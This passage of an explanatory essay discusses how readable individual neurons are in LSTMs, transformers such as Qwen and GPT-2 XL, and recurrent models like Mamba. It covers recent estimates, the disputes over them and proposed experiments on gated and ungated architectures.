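Agreement is a single task, and a network could handle it with readable neurons even if most of its other neurons were unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated the share of readable neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative values, its two "poles", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots; about 7% had two related jobs; and 2–4% were not yet understood.

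This would make transformers far more readable than LSTMs, given Karpathy's 5% for LSTM cells, but such figures depend heavily on the method. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now puts the share of GPT-2 XL neurons with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. The network's weights did not change between the two estimates, so the fortyfold difference comes entirely from the tools and criteria.

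Karpathy's 2015 estimate, made by eye, does not show what modern tools and looser criteria would find in the same LSTMs. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi similarly notes that the rise from 1.7% to 90% in transformers is not a like-for-like comparison.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings. One of Cammarata's neurons first responded to the letters "iy", then during training also to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself". Each step is easy to follow, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so whether the neuron has one meaning or three depends on how one defines a single meaning. Cammarata agrees that the percentages depend on this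 definition and on how weak an activation one includes.

A neuron in the image network InceptionV1 shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that it detects V-shapes. As with the labels of the 2015 LSTM cells, Cammarata chose this label after seeing the examples and could have fitted it to them. But the label also holds for other images, since the neuron responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

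According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that even if we can make sense of part of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. An LSTM's sentiment unit is a good example. Its label predicts a review's verdict very well, but this does not show what else the unit may respond to.

### Testing the labels

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron does on new text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, another model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

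Random text is an easy test of a neuron's description. For a neuron that responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would also score well, because few random passages mention any state. The sentiment unit had to distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, which are much more alike than random passages are.

Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test. They removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could repair, so the descriptions capture much of what the model uses the neurons for. Most neurons had one role that clearly mattered more than any other, but some had several, so Tigges and colleagues do not conclude that every neuron has one meaning.

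The tests also concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass through the model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Describing the strong activations therefore covers most of what matters for prediction on average, though a weak activation may still matter in a particular case.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model toward the word "John" both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix software with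 scripture, but its contribution is the same in both cases.

This standard differs from the one that made the sentiment unit famous. The sentiment unit's activation indicates something about the text the network has read, while the "John" neuron's activation indicates which word the model is more likely to predict, but not whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. Even if neurons rarely contribute two concepts at once, they may still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

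Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. So individual neurons can be readable even when the network spreads a piece of knowledge over many of them. The sentiment LSTM is similar, with one very informative unit and plenty of weaker information elsewhere. The LSTM's long-distance number units are different because the network needs them.

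### Gated and ungated MLP blocks

Many of these transformers have gates too. GPT-2 computes an MLP neuron from one weighted sum of the stream, while Llama and Qwen multiply two:

```
GPT-2:         n = GELU(x W_in)
Llama, Qwen:   n = SiLU(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_up)
```

SiLU multiplies a number z by σ(z), so the result is almost zero if z is strongly negative and almost z if z is large. The first factor opens or closes the neuron, and the second determines what passes through. Unlike an LSTM's forget gate, this gate acts only on a value the network has just computed, so it cannot erase one stored concept and keep another.

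A gated block's output stays the same if we double a column of W_up and halve the matching row of W_out, or if we flip the signs of both. Gated neurons therefore permit rescaling and sign flips as well as reordering, whereas GELU neurons permit only reordering. Neither kind permits a general rotation.

The gate changes the values that a neuron can take. GELU never falls below about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron's strong signals are all positive. A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two poles can have different jobs. This is a reason to count the poles separately, as Cammarata does, but it makes the 90% for Qwen, which is a share of poles, hard to compare with the 70% for GPT-2 XL, which is a share of whole neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81% of Qwen's neurons, which would remove nearly half of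 the difference. Qwen is also about 20 times larger and learned from different text, so the two figures don't show whether gates make MLP neurons more readable.

The choice of activation function can still affect how readable neurons are. In one experiment, replacing the usual function with the softmax linear unit raised the share of MLP neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, without loss of performance. This function multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1, somewhat like a gate. But the number depends on the inputs of all neurons in the layer, so the neurons compete with one another, and this competition may explain the improvement. The change may also have made some of the remaining neurons harder to read.

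Image networks provide evidence that units can be readable without gates. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, and attributes this to changes that help deep layers learn. The original network has no LSTM-style gates, and many neurons in its earlier layers were readable even before the changes.

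Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds of car. They did not mix more unrelated concepts in each neuron, although superposition would lead one to expect that. If the same is true of LSTMs, a narrow network could have readable units simply because its units represent broader concepts. This interpretation depends on the same judgments about what counts as one concept that Nanda disputes.

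To test the gate directly, one could train two versions of the same transformer on the same text, one with gated MLP blocks and one with ungated blocks. A gated neuron needs an additional set of input weights, so the versions should be compared once with equal numbers of neurons and once with equal numbers of parameters. The person or program labeling the neurons should do so without information about which network they come from, and should label random directions in the same way to provide a baseline.

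### Newer recurrent models as a test

Transformers also have readable MLP neurons, so there is little reason to think that only LSTMs have single units with a meaning. The remaining contrast concerns memory. In some LSTMs, one or two coordinates carry grammatical number across several words, and the network fails without them. None of the transformer results above shows the same for a coordinate of the residual stream. Even a clear difference here might be due to attention instead of gates, since attention gives transformers direct access to earlier words.

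Newer recurrent models offer a better comparison, because they also have to carry information forward in a memory of fixed size. Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 use different kinds of decay, which does the job of a forget gate. For the part of the memory that belongs to one head, a group of channels, the updates are roughly

```
Mamba:     sₜ = aₜ ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + new input     (aₜ is a vector)
Mamba-2:   sₜ = aₜ sₜ₋₁ + new input       (aₜ is one number)
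```

Mamba has no heads, so its line represents an equally large group of channels. By the algebra for forget gates, Mamba's decay distinguishes the axes of the memory from other directions, while Mamba-2's decay treats every direction within a head the same. If selective forgetting aligns concepts with coordinates, a concept that the network keeps and clears at different times from other concepts should lie closer to an axis in Mamba than in Mamba-2, where selective forgetting should only sort concepts into different heads.

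Each Mamba channel has several memory coordinates, and their decay rates rise and fall together. The network can clear a fast coordinate while keeping a slow one in the same channel, but not the reverse, so only coordinates in separate channels can be cleared fully independently. Both models also apply elementwise functions to the memory inputs, and these could single out axes even within a Mamba-2 head.

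The three Mamba models that de Varda and colleagues studied behaved much like the transformers, but this does not test the prediction, because they recorded the residual stream that connects Mamba's layers and the decay acts on a separate memory inside each layer. Their code is public, so one could adapt it to record and rotate that memory, both in Mamba and within the heads of Mamba-2.

xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM, even allows the comparison within one network. It can combine blocks in which each memory cell has its own gates with blocks that store a matrix per head and use one forget gate for the whole matrix. Both kinds of block then learn from the same text with the same optimiser, though they may take on different tasks. To allow for this, one would choose concepts that a probe can read equally well from both, and then compare how much a random rotation reduces the match with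 the best single coordinate. If the reduction is no larger in the blocks with separate gates, selective forgetting probably contributes little to the alignment.
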